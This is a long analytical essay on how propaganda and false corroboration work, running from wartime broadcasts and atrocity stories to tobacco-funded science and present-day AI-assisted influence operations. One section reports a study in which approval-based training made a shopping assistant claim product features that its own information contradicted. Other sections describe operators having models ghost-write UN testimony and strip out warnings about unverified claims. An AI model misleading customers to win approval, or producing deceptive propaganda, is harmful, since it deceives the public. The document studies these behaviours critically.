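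Rowen reports that straight news and events filled 90 per cent of Atlantiksender's airtime, and that 99 out of 100 of the Calais station's reports from the front were accurate, while the other was a falsehood requested by military deception officers. These figures are probably impressions, because the British destroyed most of the records at the end of the war. Smithsonian Magazine describes a looser practice, in which broadcasts slightly exaggerated the speed of Allied advances and the number of German casualties. These exaggerations were consistent with Delmer's rule if his staff knew the real figures, but they are hard to reconcile with 99 accurate reports out of 100.

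By the spring of 1945, the British had little reason to preserve credibility for later. They used the big transmitter to break into official German stations on the same frequencies. One false announcement in April told civilians to evacuate to seven zones in central and southern Germany where they would be safe from bombing. German radio warned its listeners that the enemy was broadcasting counterfeit instructions, and the British began opening their own announcements with the same warning. Because the false announcements appeared to come from German radio, they damaged its credibility rather than Delmer's.

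### A newspaper for German troops

From 25 April 1944, American aircraft dropped Delmer's newspaper, *Nachrichten für die Truppe* ("News for the Troops"), on German forces in northern France every night. During the invasion of Normandy, the print run ranged from 250,000 to 750,000 copies. The paper used much the same material as Soldatensender Calais, mixing harmless news with items that had a subversive slant. According to Streatfield, it made no direct appeals to the reader.

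The newspaper was gray propaganda because it did not carry its publisher's name, but a soldier who picked it up after an American bomber had passed could easily guess who published it. Hiding the source probably did little to persuade him. He had to find the news useful enough to keep reading, and Rowen describes the reporting as almost always impeccable. But a large circulation does not show that the newspaper changed how soldiers behaved.

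### How committees approved rumours

A rumour has no station or newspaper behind it, so a false one doesn't damage an outlet's record for accuracy. The Political Warfare Executive called its invented rumours "sibs", from a Latin word for hissing or whispering. It produced more than 2,000 in 1941, about 40 a week, according to *Poisoned sweetmeats* (Woodward, 2018), a post from a Durham University research project.

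The executive's own staff invented some of the rumours, and the armed forces, the intelligence services and the Foreign Office suggested others. An Underground Propaganda committee met weekly to consider the lists. It sent military rumours to the Inter-Service Security Board or the Joint Intelligence Committee for approval, and all others to the Foreign Office. British agents then repeated the approved rumours in neutral cities such as Lisbon, Istanbul and Dublin, where people from both sides met.

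The committees knew that the rumours were invented, so they did not need to check them for accuracy. The choice of approving bodies suggests that they worried about the rumours' military and diplomatic effects. The security and intelligence bodies knew enough to notice if an invented story about a landing happened to describe a real plan, or contradicted something that deception officers wanted the Germans to believe. The Foreign Office was well placed to stop a rumour that would cause trouble with a neutral country. Early in the war, the security board had also asked to know the main theme of British propaganda so that it could coordinate its rumours with it.

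The best sibs attached a falsehood to something the audience already believed. In 1939, Germany wrongly claimed to have sunk the aircraft carrier *Ark Royal*. When a German submarine did sink it in November 1941, the executive spread a rumour that both claims were true because the first ship had sunk in 1939 and the second was a secret duplicate. Germans who welcomed this confirmation of their own news also had to consider that the Royal Navy might have a copy of every ship.

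Approved rumours were not always good. One in circulation was that the British were releasing man-eating sharks into the English Channel. An agent who worked with the rumours said that some seemed to have been "thought up after a good lunch at the club", and David Garnett, who wrote an official history of the executive, complained that too many people were involved.

### Misleading without a false statement

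A propagandist can avoid being caught in a lie by making only true statements. Suppose a man is selling a car that often fails to start. When a buyer asks whether it has any problems, he replies that it started perfectly on the coldest morning of last week. This is true, but the buyer will conclude that the car is reliable.

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers et al., 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, in negotiation. Many negotiators preferred paltering to lying outright. Those who paltered tended to get a better deal than those who were honest, but their negotiations were more likely to break down, and their reputations suffered if the other side found out. In judging the same act, palterers focused on the truth of their words, while the people they had misled focused on the false impression and were especially critical when the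 misleading answer followed a direct question. An organisation could therefore find it easier to ask its staff to mislead with true statements than to lie, though not necessarily easier to excuse the deception afterwards.

Accurate stories can also mislead far more people than false ones because they circulate more widely. In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) tested 130 vaccine headlines in experiments with 18,725 participants. They then used ratings from members of the public and machine learning to predict how each of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021 had affected Americans' intention to get a Covid-19 vaccine. They multiplied each predicted effect by the number of people who had seen the link.

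Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view than unflagged ones, but few people saw them. They received 8.7 million views, about 0.3 per cent of all views of vaccine links. A single *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated reached nearly 55 million people. It was accurate, but many readers could take it to mean that the vaccine had killed him. In total, unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines lowered predicted intentions to get vaccinated by about 2.3 percentage points per Facebook user, 46 times the 0.05-point drop from flagged stories.

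These are estimates of what people intended to do, based largely on headlines, not counts of people who went unvaccinated. There is also no reason to think the newspaper wanted to discourage vaccination. But someone who did could share its story without inventing anything, and a fact-checker would have little to correct.

### Models that learn to please the customer

AI systems can learn to mislead in both ways when their training rewards them for pleasing people. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with an AI shopping assistant. They examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training in which a model learns to produce replies that people rate highly. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard for whether they are true.

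In each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a high-resolution screen. The researchers made three versions of each scenario, in which the assistant's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or gave no indication either way. The table gives the percentage of replies from one model, Llama-3-8b, that told the customer the product had the feature.

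| What the assistant's information showed | Before training on approval | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The training did not seem to confuse the model about the facts. Liang and colleagues asked it separately, in multiple-choice form, how likely each statement was to be true, and compared the answers with what it had told customers. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the model's estimate that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement. The index is 0 if the model always says what it believes or always says the opposite, since both require keeping track of the truth. It is 1 if the model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285. Delmer's stations would have scored low on this measure,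 because his staff kept careful track of what was true even when they lied.

Misleading truths also became more common and more harmful. An assistant might, for example, truthfully praise a fund's past returns and leave out the risk. A misleading truth reduced the value of the customer's purchase by 0.49 on the researchers' scale before training and by 0.89 afterwards. The harm from unsupported claims hardly changed.

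These results come from small models that were already dated in 2025, and the increases were much smaller on two other sets of test questions. Another AI model, which judged whether replies were misleading, agreed with the majority of human judges in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, but those judges often disagreed with one another. The jump in false claims about products is therefore firmer evidence than the counts of misleading truths. Liang and colleagues also tested larger models with prompts that asked them to serve both a customer and a company whose interests conflicted. These prompts increased misleading truths and other forms of bullshit without further training, much as the institutional prompts in JANUS slanted the wording of accurate summaries.

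### Instructions left in the published articles

The pro-Russian campaign Storm-1516 has left evidence of what an operator asked a model to write. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 French articles from 84 of the campaign's websites, which imitated news outlets, with 2,385 articles that journalists wrote for the French newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France over the same year.

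The campaign's articles were vaguer, more negative and more opinionated than those in the real newspapers. On average, 11 per cent of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32 per cent in the real newspapers. One article accused President Macron's government of worsening an "already critical economic situation" by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

On 50 of the 84 sites, at least one article contained traces of the model's instructions or its replies to them. Some included stray English phrases, and others included text presenting the model as an expert with over 30 years of experience. One article about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein began with a ten-point checklist of the model's progress. The instructions were to rewrite an existing article in French, remove any mention of other media, condemn Macron, the Ukrainian president and Ukraine's military leaders, and write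 positively about Vladimir Putin. The checklist listed the instruction about France's economic problems as not applicable because the original article did not mention them, followed by a note that the rewrite subtly included some economic criticism anyway.

The order to remove other media would help explain why the articles cited so few sources. But the full checklist appeared in only one article. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of using AI from those of writing propaganda, since people can write vague, poorly sourced propaganda too. Icard and colleagues used an AI model to find the leaked instructions and did not check its results against human judgements, so their counts are approximate.

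The checklist tells the model whom to condemn and whom to praise, and leaves it to find the grounds. It contains no specific false claim. Only its last instruction, not to write about people the original does not mention, resembles Delmer's rule against accidental lies. The researchers did not test whether the model generally followed this instruction. In the Epstein article, the model had to break it if the source did not mention Putin or the Ukrainian president, because other instructions required the model to include them.

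### Who knows which statements are false

Delmer's staff knew which items in a night's broadcast were false because they had put them there, so Delmer could ration his lies and keep them consistent. An operator who sends thousands of articles through a checklist cannot do this without checking the output to find out which claims are false. The leaked instructions suggest that nobody at Storm-1516 read some of the articles before publishing them.

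This contrast does not hold for every AI operation. The Iranian staff who attributed false claims to RAND and Brookings presumably knew the institutes had not made them. Whoever devised the fabricated stories that Storm-1516 spreads also knew they were false. When an operator chooses the lie and a model only writes it up, the operator knows as much about the central claim as Delmer did about his.

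Even then, the operator may not know about details the model has invented. A model told to report falsely that the port's insurer has stopped paying widows might add a widow's name, a date and a sum of money. If a woman with that name lives near the port and still receives her pension, the report makes a false claim about a real person that the operator did not intend. In Delmer's office, someone would have had to make up the name and could have checked it.

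An operator could restore some of this control by hiring an editor or by asking a model to check each claim. The shopping assistant's separate answers show that a model can retain accurate information even when its replies don't reflect it. But such checks are unreliable, since the trained prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' experiment judged some of the claims they had invented to be true. Making a model more persuasive also tends to make it less accurate, so operators with the strongest reason to check its claims may also find the most errors to correct.

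Many operators may not think it worthwhile to build trust with accurate news. Delmer needed soldiers to tune in again the next night, but the 84 Storm-1516 sites have all since shut down. A site has little credibility to lose if its operators expect it to disappear. Such networks make almost no effort to earn trust and rely instead on volume or on imitating outlets that already have it.

A general-purpose AI assistant is closer to Soldatensender Calais. People ask it for recipes, translations and help with spreadsheets, and they can often see that the answers work. An operator could instruct it to slant its answers about a single product or election. Users who could not check those answers would probably judge them by the ones they had checked.

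## False witnesses and false confirmation

People often accept a claim they cannot check because someone they trust seems to have checked it. Suppose country A wants the dockworkers in country B to believe that the port's insurer has stopped paying widows. A's officials find a woman who will say so, and a panel of retired judges in A publishes her statement. A newspaper in B reports that judges have found that the widows are not being paid. The union's bulletin quotes the newspaper, and a member of parliament quotes the bulletin. The claim now seems to have a witness, a panel of judges, two publications and a politician behind it, but only the woman claims to know anything about the payments, and nobody has asked the insurer.

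Additional sources add evidence only if they make their own inquiries. Suppose three newspapers each confirm one in ten of the false stories they investigate. If they investigate separately and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will confirm the same false story only one time in a thousand. If the second and third copy the first, that rises to one time in ten, and three reports are no stronger evidence than one. Readers usually cannot tell whether the newspapers investigated separately or copied.

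Even the witness may be sincere, because the method requires only a claim that the audience cannot check and a respected person or body that repeats it without checking it.

### The Bryce Report

Within weeks of the German invasion in August 1914, the Belgian government issued three reports accusing German troops of war crimes. Members of Parliament and newspapers called for a British inquiry, and on 15 September the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, instructed the Home Secretary to arrange one, according to the Western Front Association's *The Truth About German Atrocities* (2008).

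The Home Office spent three or four months collecting evidence before there was a committee to consider it. In its own account, reproduced in *The Bryce Report (excerpts)*, the committee mentions more than 1,200 depositions. Most came from Belgian civilians whose towns and villages the German army had passed through, and others from Belgian and British soldiers. The examiners who wrote them down had legal training and instructions not to lead the witnesses, but no authority to put anyone under oath.

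Asquith chose Viscount Bryce, a historian who had been ambassador to the United States until 1913, to lead the committee. Bryce had long been concerned about atrocities, and had joined a campaign on behalf of Bulgarians under Ottoman rule as early as 1876, according to History Ireland's *James Bryce and the politics of inhumanity*. The jurist Sir Frederick Pollock and the historian H. A. L. Fisher served with him. The committee published its report on 12 May 1915, days after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*. The report left out many of the most sensational accounts, according to the Willa Cather Foundation's *The Bryce Committee*, but still made headlines around the world. It greatly influenced opinion in the United States, according to History Ireland.

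The encyclopedia article *Committee on Alleged German Outrages* notes that the committee interviewed no witnesses and acknowledged this in its preamble. It relied on unsworn statements and hearsay that it thought other evidence had independently corroborated. The depositions then went into storage at the Home Office.

Outsiders could do little to check the report, because the German army held the towns and the Home Office held the depositions. But the committee could have called some of the witnesses, many of whom were living in Britain, and asked how they knew what they described. Instead, it relied on agreement between the written statements. Refugees from the same district may have shared rumours as well as experiences, so their statements could agree even if none of them had seen the events.

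Much of what the witnesses said was true. *The German Corpse Factory* (Neander, 2013), a history of a later propaganda story, begins with the real crimes the German army committed in Belgium and France in August and September 1914. Historians now accept that German troops killed thousands of civilians there, but they are much more doubtful about many of the individual accounts of mutilation and sadism. The scholarly encyclopedia article *Othering/Atrocity Propaganda* (1914-1918-online, 2014) describes Allied propaganda in general as combining real violations of the laws of war with exaggeration.

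The Bryce Report is therefore a poor example of an invented atrocity, although writers often use it as one. Respected people endorsed true and false statements alike, and a reader in Boston could not tell them apart.

### The German "corpse factory"

In 1917, newspapers around the world reported that Germany was boiling down its own dead soldiers for fat. Rumours of this kind had circulated since 1915, according to *100 years of Fake News* (Clarke, 2017). The British naval blockade had left Germany short of fats, and the German army did run plants that processed dead horses. Neander and Clarke between them trace how the rumours became a news story.

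| Date in 1917 | Publication | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| March | *North China Herald* | A claim that a German admiral had boasted of extracting glycerine from dead soldiers |
| 24 March | *L'Echo Belge*, a Belgian exile newspaper in Amsterdam | A detailed description of a factory that turned soldiers' bodies into fat |
| 10 April | *Berliner Lokal-Anzeiger* | A true report that mentioned an army plant for animal carcasses |
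| 12 and 13 April | Three French newspapers | Versions of the Belgian story, one of which emphasised soap |
| 17 April | *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* | The Belgian story together with a mistranslation of the Berlin report |
| 17 April | Reuters | Worldwide distribution |
| 19 April | *Manawatu Herald*, New Zealand | The factory story for readers on the other side of the world |

The Berlin report supplied the apparent confirmation. Its writer, Karl Rosner, had driven through Evergnicourt, a French village north of Reims, and noticed a smell like boiling glue. He mentioned that it came from the army's *Kadaververwertungsanstalt*, or carcass utilisation plant. *Kadaver* normally means the body of an animal, but the *Daily Mail* treated his remark as a "callous admission" that the plant was extracting oil from dead soldiers. The British version also turned *Leim*, German for glue, into "lime".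 In a comment on Clarke's article, the propaganda scholar Randal Marlin points out that "lime" would have made English readers think of the quicklime used on corpses, whereas "glue" would have suggested horses.

The Belgian story placed its factory elsewhere, near Gerolstein in Germany. In the version printed by *The Times*, workers in oilskins pushed bundles of bodies towards a moving chain of hooks. By printing the two accounts together, the newspapers made it seem that an anonymous Belgian and a Berlin journalist had described the same factory. A German newspaper had no obvious reason to invent such a story about its own army, so its supposed admission was more convincing than Allied accusations.

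The story gained details as it spread. The Manawatu Herald's *German Dead* (1917) told New Zealanders that the factory employed two chemists and eighty men, who could not leave the premises. The *Daily Express* claimed that every German army area had such a factory and that the Germans had admitted it.

A British editor could have checked the story by reading another German newspaper. On 12 April, five days before *The Times* printed its account, the *Frankfurter Zeitung* published Egon Kalkschmidt's description of his visit to the carcass plant. Kalkschmidt, who had apparently been travelling with Rosner, wrote that the boilers held skinned horses and slaughterhouse waste, and yielded two barrels of fat a day. Newspapers searching the German press for admissions had little reason to look for a harmless explanation. When the German government protested that they had mistranslated *Kadaver*,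 its denial was easy to dismiss because a guilty government would have said the same.

British ministers stopped short of confirming the story. Lord Robert Cecil of the Foreign Office told the Commons on 30 April that he had no information beyond the extract from the German press, but that, given what else the German army had done, there was "nothing incredible in the present charge". The army's real crimes in Belgium made the story believable despite the lack of evidence about the factory.

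The War Office investigated the story and became more convinced of it. According to Hansard (1925), the record of parliamentary debates, British forces soon captured a German army order about delivering bodies to these plants. Officials consulted German dictionaries and anatomical works, found that *Kadaver* could refer to human bodies, and concluded that the order corroborated the newspapers. They had not established that the word meant this in the order, and their misreading of a genuine document gave the story a second German source.

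Historians disagree about whether anyone deliberately started the story. In 1925, the *New York Times* reported that John Charteris, the former head of intelligence at British headquarters in France, had told guests at a private dinner that he started it by moving a caption from a photograph of dead horses to one of dead soldiers and sending the result to a newspaper in Shanghai. When he returned to Britain, he denied saying this. Clarke found a letter in which an officer of MI7, a military propaganda branch, offers "a photograph of Kadavers, forwarded by General Charteris for propaganda purposes". The photograph is dated September 1917, five months after the story appeared in *The Times*. This shows that Charteris helped to exploit the story, but not that he invented it.

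Another MI7 officer, Hugh Pollard, boasted to his cousin that he had thought of it himself, but the cousin did not publish this recollection until 1970. Neander thinks that British propagandists shaped existing rumours into a story for China, and that newspapers and their readers then kept reinforcing one another. Badsey, in *The British Propaganda Effort 1914-1919*, warns more generally against the influence of Arthur Ponsonby, a Labour politician whose 1928 book attributed almost every wartime tall story to deliberate government propaganda. A rumour that nobody designed could have been falsely confirmed in the same way.

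Charteris's reported remarks revived the matter in Parliament. On 24 November 1925, the war secretary explained why his department had believed the story but would not disown it. According to Hansard, the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the Commons on 2 December that the German chancellor had authorised him to say there was "never any foundation" for the story, and that the British government accepted this. Germany had first made that denial in 1917. Chamberlain did not formally apologise or mention who had spread the story, although Neander describes his statement as both a formal apology and an admission that Allied propagandists had made the story up. The memory of the hoax later led some British and American officials to doubt true reports of the Holocaust.

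### Nayirah's testimony

Within weeks of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, a group called Citizens for a Free Kuwait appeared in Washington. Despite its name, it received about 95 per cent of its money from the Kuwaiti government, according to *Kuwait's "Stolen" Incubators* (1992), an investigation by the human rights organisation Middle East Watch. The group hired Hill and Knowlton, then one of the largest public relations firms in the United States. The firm received $5.6 million for work between August and December and assigned 75 employees to it, including Craig Fuller, who had been George Bush's chief of staff when Bush was vice president. MERIP's *the news industry* (1992) puts the cost of the whole campaign at $10 million. Hill and Knowlton also tested which messages moved Americans most.

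On 10 October, the Congressional Human Rights Caucus held a hearing on Iraqi abuses. Hill and Knowlton, which had close and long-standing links with the caucus, organised the Kuwaiti side. The caucus was an informal group of members of Congress, not a congressional committee, and its witnesses did not testify under oath. Even MERIP's critical article mistakenly calls it a committee.

The most memorable witness was a 15-year-old girl introduced only as Nayirah. She said she had volunteered at al-Addan hospital, south of Kuwait City, and had seen Iraqi soldiers take 15 babies out of incubators, remove the incubators and leave the babies "on the cold floor to die". Lauri Fitz-Pegado of Hill and Knowlton had coached her, according to a trade newsletter quoted by Sheldon Rampton of the website PR Watch. The audience did not learn that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United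 States.

On 27 November, another witness, who described himself as a surgeon, told the UN Security Council that he had supervised the burial of 120 newborn babies, and had himself buried 40 that soldiers had taken from incubators. He was Ibrahim Bahbahani, an orthodontist, and Kuwait's ambassador had presented him under a different name. Hill and Knowlton had organised this appearance too. In December, Amnesty International published an anonymous source's claim that 312 babies had died after being taken from incubators. President Bush repeatedly cited the incubator story, and several senators mentioned it when explaining their support for the war resolution, which the Senate passed by 52 votes to 47 on 12 January 1991.

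A senator could point to an eyewitness, a doctor, a respected human rights organisation and the president. Although the witnesses were not simply copying one another, as the newspapers of 1917 had, they were not independent. Bahbahani and Amnesty's source were both senior officials of the Kuwaiti Red Crescent, which, according to Middle East Watch, made them government employees. Nayirah's father represented the same government.

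Nobody could inspect the hospitals during the occupation. Iraq's deputy prime minister had threatened "to cut off the leg of any person" who entered Kuwait to investigate without permission. But the caucus could have asked Nayirah for her surname and told the public who her father was. Amnesty could have compared its figure with the number of incubators in Kuwait, which exiled health officials put at about 200.

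After the October hearing, Middle East Watch found doctors and administrators who had been working at al-Addan, and they discounted Nayirah's account. The organisation announced in December and January that it could not confirm the story. Several Kuwaiti health workers told its researchers that groups affiliated with their government had warned them not to speak out unless they endorsed the story. A journalist would therefore have found fewer experts willing to contradict Nayirah than the evidence warranted.

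In March 1991, after the war, Middle East Watch investigators checked the story in full by visiting every hospital from which Iraqi soldiers had supposedly taken incubators. At the Maternity Hospital, where most versions of the story were set, they accounted for all of the roughly 90 incubators. Al-Addan hospital still had about 25, the same number as before the invasion. Doctors who had worked throughout the occupation, and who readily described other Iraqi atrocities, denied that this one had happened.

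The investigators also found a possible origin for the burial stories. On 24 August 1990, workers at al-Rigga cemetery buried thirty infants, more than in a normal month. Nineteen had died before the Iraqis arrived, and their bodies had remained in morgues because families had fled and hospitals were short of staff. Bahbahani admitted that he and his colleagues had not examined the bodies they buried, and told ABC News in 1991 that he did not know whether the babies had been in incubators. He may have believed what he told the Security Council, but he did not mention his uncertainty to it.

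Amnesty withdrew its support for the story in April 1991. John MacArthur's article in the *New York Times* on 6 January 1992 revealed who Nayirah was. Hill and Knowlton replied that she had worked at the hospital under an assumed name, but nobody publicly produced proof. Middle East Watch concluded that her claim had no apparent basis, but left open whether the story's promoters knew it was false.

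### Testimony written for the United Nations

Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse of its models describes an operation that resembles Hill and Knowlton's work in several ways. A single user ran a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an international Islamist movement, and Anthropic linked the campaign with high confidence to United Arab Emirates (UAE) officials. Part of it concerned the war in Sudan. Some UN special rapporteurs, who are independent human rights experts, had criticised the UAE's conduct there.

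The user had the model write complete testimony for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council. The instructions ensured that neither speech mentioned the UAE, so diplomats would have believed they were hearing independent local witnesses rather than a government with a stake in the war. The user also created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real human rights group, and published state-written reports under its name. About 300 fake influencer accounts were available to spread the campaign's material. An internal report described the network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset".

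Anthropic is inconsistent about what happened next. Its list of general trends refers to ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the council, but in the detailed case study it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience. It is also unclear whether the two speakers knew who had written their words or whether the testimony was false. Anthropic does establish an attempt to conceal the author and the author's interest.

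Copying a real group can be harder to detect than setting up a new one. Anyone who looked into Citizens for a Free Kuwait could find out who funded it from its Justice Department filings. Someone who looked up the copied organisation might find a genuine history of human rights work and stop there. To discover the deception, they would have to ask the real group whether the report was its own. The user also had the model compile dossiers on the special rapporteurs who had criticised the UAE. They were among the people most likely to notice something wrong with the testimony.

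### A former editor's echoes in Moldova

The second operation relied more on repetition than on witnesses. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, the local branch of a Russian state news outlet, used the model to turn Moldovan and Romanian news, opinion polls and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles. The material appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, and other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated it. Anthropic calls the result "false verification loops", because readers who saw the same story in several places could think it had been independently confirmed. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

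The corpse factory story spread through newspapers that mostly had their own reasons for printing it. In Moldova, many of the outlets already shared a political allegiance, so a reader who knew this could have discounted the repetition. Each item may also have reached few people. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to the model's output had roughly 2,000 views. But the Moldovan outlets already had readers, unlike LKM's invented newsrooms.

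Anthropic reports that an unnamed user in a Russian state media operation produced claims that the model flagged as unverified, then told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Uncertainty had disappeared from earlier stories too, including Bahbahani's account of the burials, but often gradually, as people repeated what they had heard. This user saw the warnings and asked for their removal in a single instruction, and so cannot claim to have mistaken the material for established fact.

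The model's output also contained the only known warning in this process, and readers were never meant to see that warning. A warning to the operator protects the public only if the operator is honest. The provider can look for instructions of this kind, but the editors who reprint the article see only the confident version.

### Cheap documents and scarce forums

AI makes evidence much easier to produce. The Home Office needed months and many examiners to collect its 1,200 depositions from real people. One man in rural Bangladesh, another of Anthropic's cases, used a program that called the model to write at least 300 false news stories and 1,500 headlines. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic forged letters from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry.

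Agreement between written statements, which the Bryce committee treated as corroboration, is now much weaker evidence. An operator can ask a model for fifty accounts of the same event that agree on the main points and differ on small ones, as honest witnesses' accounts do. Questioning a witness further in writing is also a weaker test than it was. In an operation linked to an Iranian opposition group, the model read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved.

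The model did not give any of these operators a place in a trusted forum. Kuwait reached the caucus through a firm with connections there, and it had a real girl to put in front of the cameras. The UAE-linked user still needed two people who could speak at the council in Geneva, which restricts who may do so. The former Sputnik editor already had a career in Russian state media. A better model would not have made any of these advantages much easier to obtain.

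The people who run such forums can therefore still ask who the witness is, who wrote the statement and who is paying, which the caucus did not make public in 1990. The answers may be false, but a real person has to give them and risk exposure. Forums that accept written evidence from people they never meet have less protection, because an operator can supply both the statement and the person who supposedly signed it.

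## Sponsored experts and trusted advisers

A sponsor can use a false witness to make people believe that something happened, or an expert to make them doubt something they have good reason to believe.

Suppose independent engineers find that worn cables cause most of the crane accidents in a port. The company that owns the cranes does not want to buy new cables, but dockworkers would probably not believe a denial, because they would expect one. So the company openly founds a research institute and pays respected engineers to study high winds, poor lighting and tired operators. Each engineer works honestly and finds that his subject contributes to accidents. If there were already five studies of cables and the institute pays for twenty on other causes, only a fifth of the research concerns cables. The institute's director can then tell reporters, accurately, that accidents have many causes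 and that research continues. The dockworkers conclude that the main cause is still unknown and keep using the cranes.

Kuwait needed Americans to believe Nayirah, whereas the crane company only needs the question to look open, because the company saves money as long as nothing changes. But it must pay for years of research, and it needs scientists with good reputations and reporters who give both sides equal space.

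### The tobacco industry's research committee

In December 1953, the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for the industry's survival, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, organised the meeting. PBS dates it to 15 December, while *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a page on the industry-monitoring website TobaccoTactics, gives the 14th. The companies turned to Hill and Knowlton, which described the matter in a memorandum of 24 December as "a serious problem of public relations".

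John Hill had given up smoking for his health in the early 1940s. According to Brandt, in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, Hill based his advice on the observations that advertising could not restore confidence, because everyone knew it served the advertiser, and that people thought of science as disinterested. His staff rejected personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances that cigarettes were safe. They looked instead for scientists who already doubted the link with cancer, distrusted statistical methods or had another explanation for the disease.

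The companies announced their plan in January 1954 in the "Frank Statement", an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers, according to TobaccoTactics' *Hill & Knowlton*. It promised research into tobacco and health and said the companies "always have and always will cooperate closely" with those who protect public health, as quoted in PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*. Offering to pay for more research also implied that the existing studies were not good enough.

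The new body was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill and Knowlton ran for the companies. Its name showed that it belonged to the industry, so it was not a front organisation in the usual sense, but the companies misled the public about its purpose. It later became the Council for Tobacco Research, dropping "Industry" from its name.

The committee's choice of research let it fund real science and still serve the companies. In a 1963 document quoted by TobaccoTactics, the law firm Covington & Burling described most of the work as "diffuse and of a broad, basic nature" and not designed to test the case against cigarettes. A biologist with one of these grants could do excellent work on how cells grow. Her study would add to the total that the industry could cite, but it could not settle whether smoking caused cancer because she had not studied that question.

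By 1969, someone at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson had stated the aim in a memorandum: "Doubt is our product." SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces the memorandum, whose author is uncertain. The author called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and proposed adding defensive text to cigarette advertisements, the medium Hill had distrusted. The author also wrote that a controversy would create a chance to put across "the real facts about smoking and health", and so may have seen doubt as a step towards persuading people that cigarettes were safe.

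Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the industry's Tobacco Institute, described the campaign in a May 1972 memorandum, which SourceWatch also quotes. He wrote that the industry had for nearly twenty years followed "a holding strategy" of creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it". If his account were complete, the campaign would have consisted largely of statements that were true but misleading.

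The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, federal judge Kessler (2006) found that they had for decades "falsely denied, distorted and minimized" the harm of smoking. According to JURIST's *DC Circuit affirms Phillip Morris case giving major victory for plaintiffs* (2009), she relied on live testimony from 84 witnesses, written testimony from 162 and about 14,000 documents. She called the research committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle". Her opinion also covers research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers, including "special projects" and the development of expert witnesses. The *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* held the companies liable under an anti-racketeering law, and an appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

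Kessler did not accept everything the government alleged. She also found that scientists had not yet reached a consensus between 1953 and the Surgeon General's report of 1964, which represented one. A scientist who expressed doubt in 1954 could therefore have been sincere. But she found that the companies recognised the link in their own documents while they campaigned against it in public.

Some of the tobacco industry's experts knew whom they were helping. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes J. J. Boddewyn, a professor whose name appeared on reports for the International Advertising Association in 1983 and 1986. Neither report disclosed his ties to the industry, so someone who read only those reports would have taken him for an independent academic. He agreed to testify before a parliamentary committee in New Zealand for $10,000 plus travel.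 In a 1989 journal article, he admitted that he was biased because the industry had paid him to testify as an expert in the United States and Canada.

### The Pentagon's television analysts

The Pentagon recruited its experts by offering them access to senior officials and information. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American television networks hired retired military officers to explain the wars that followed. *A Pentagon Campaign* (Barstow, 2008), a *New York Times* investigation, described how the Defense Department used these officers to build support for its policies. The newspaper had sued the department to obtain 8,000 pages of emails, transcripts and other records.

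Torie Clarke, a former public relations executive, ran the department's public affairs office. She believed that people are most influenced by speakers who seem authoritative and independent. She had begun recruiting "key influentials" before the attacks, much as Bernays had recommended reaching the "key men" of every group. Her staff eventually recruited more than 75 retired officers. A former aide said that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, approved every invitation.

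The officers attended private briefings, received talking points and travelled to Iraq at the Pentagon's invitation. They were told not to quote their briefers directly or describe their contacts with the department. On air, they could deliver the administration's messages, in the words of internal documents, "in the form of their own opinions". In June 2005, after Amnesty International had condemned the detention centre at Guantánamo Bay, the Pentagon flew about ten analysts there for a day. One of them, the retired general Donald Shepperd, told CNN by telephone that afternoon that the impressions people were getting from the media were "totally false".

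The networks paid many of the analysts $500 to $1,000 per appearance. Together, the analysts also represented more than 150 military contractors as lobbyists, executives, board members or consultants, and meetings with senior officials were valuable in that business. Viewers rarely learned of these ties. Barstow found no evidence in the documents that anyone had exchanged favourable commentary for a contract, but several analysts said persistent critics lost their access.

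Many of these men probably believed most of what they said. "It is very hard for me to criticize the United States Army," said William Nash, a retired general who worked for ABC. "It is my life." Others criticised the war, and one CBS analyst said he told his network about his outside work and avoided stories that touched on it. The clearest deception came from analysts who admitted keeping quiet about their doubts to protect their access. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had given the analysts only factual information.

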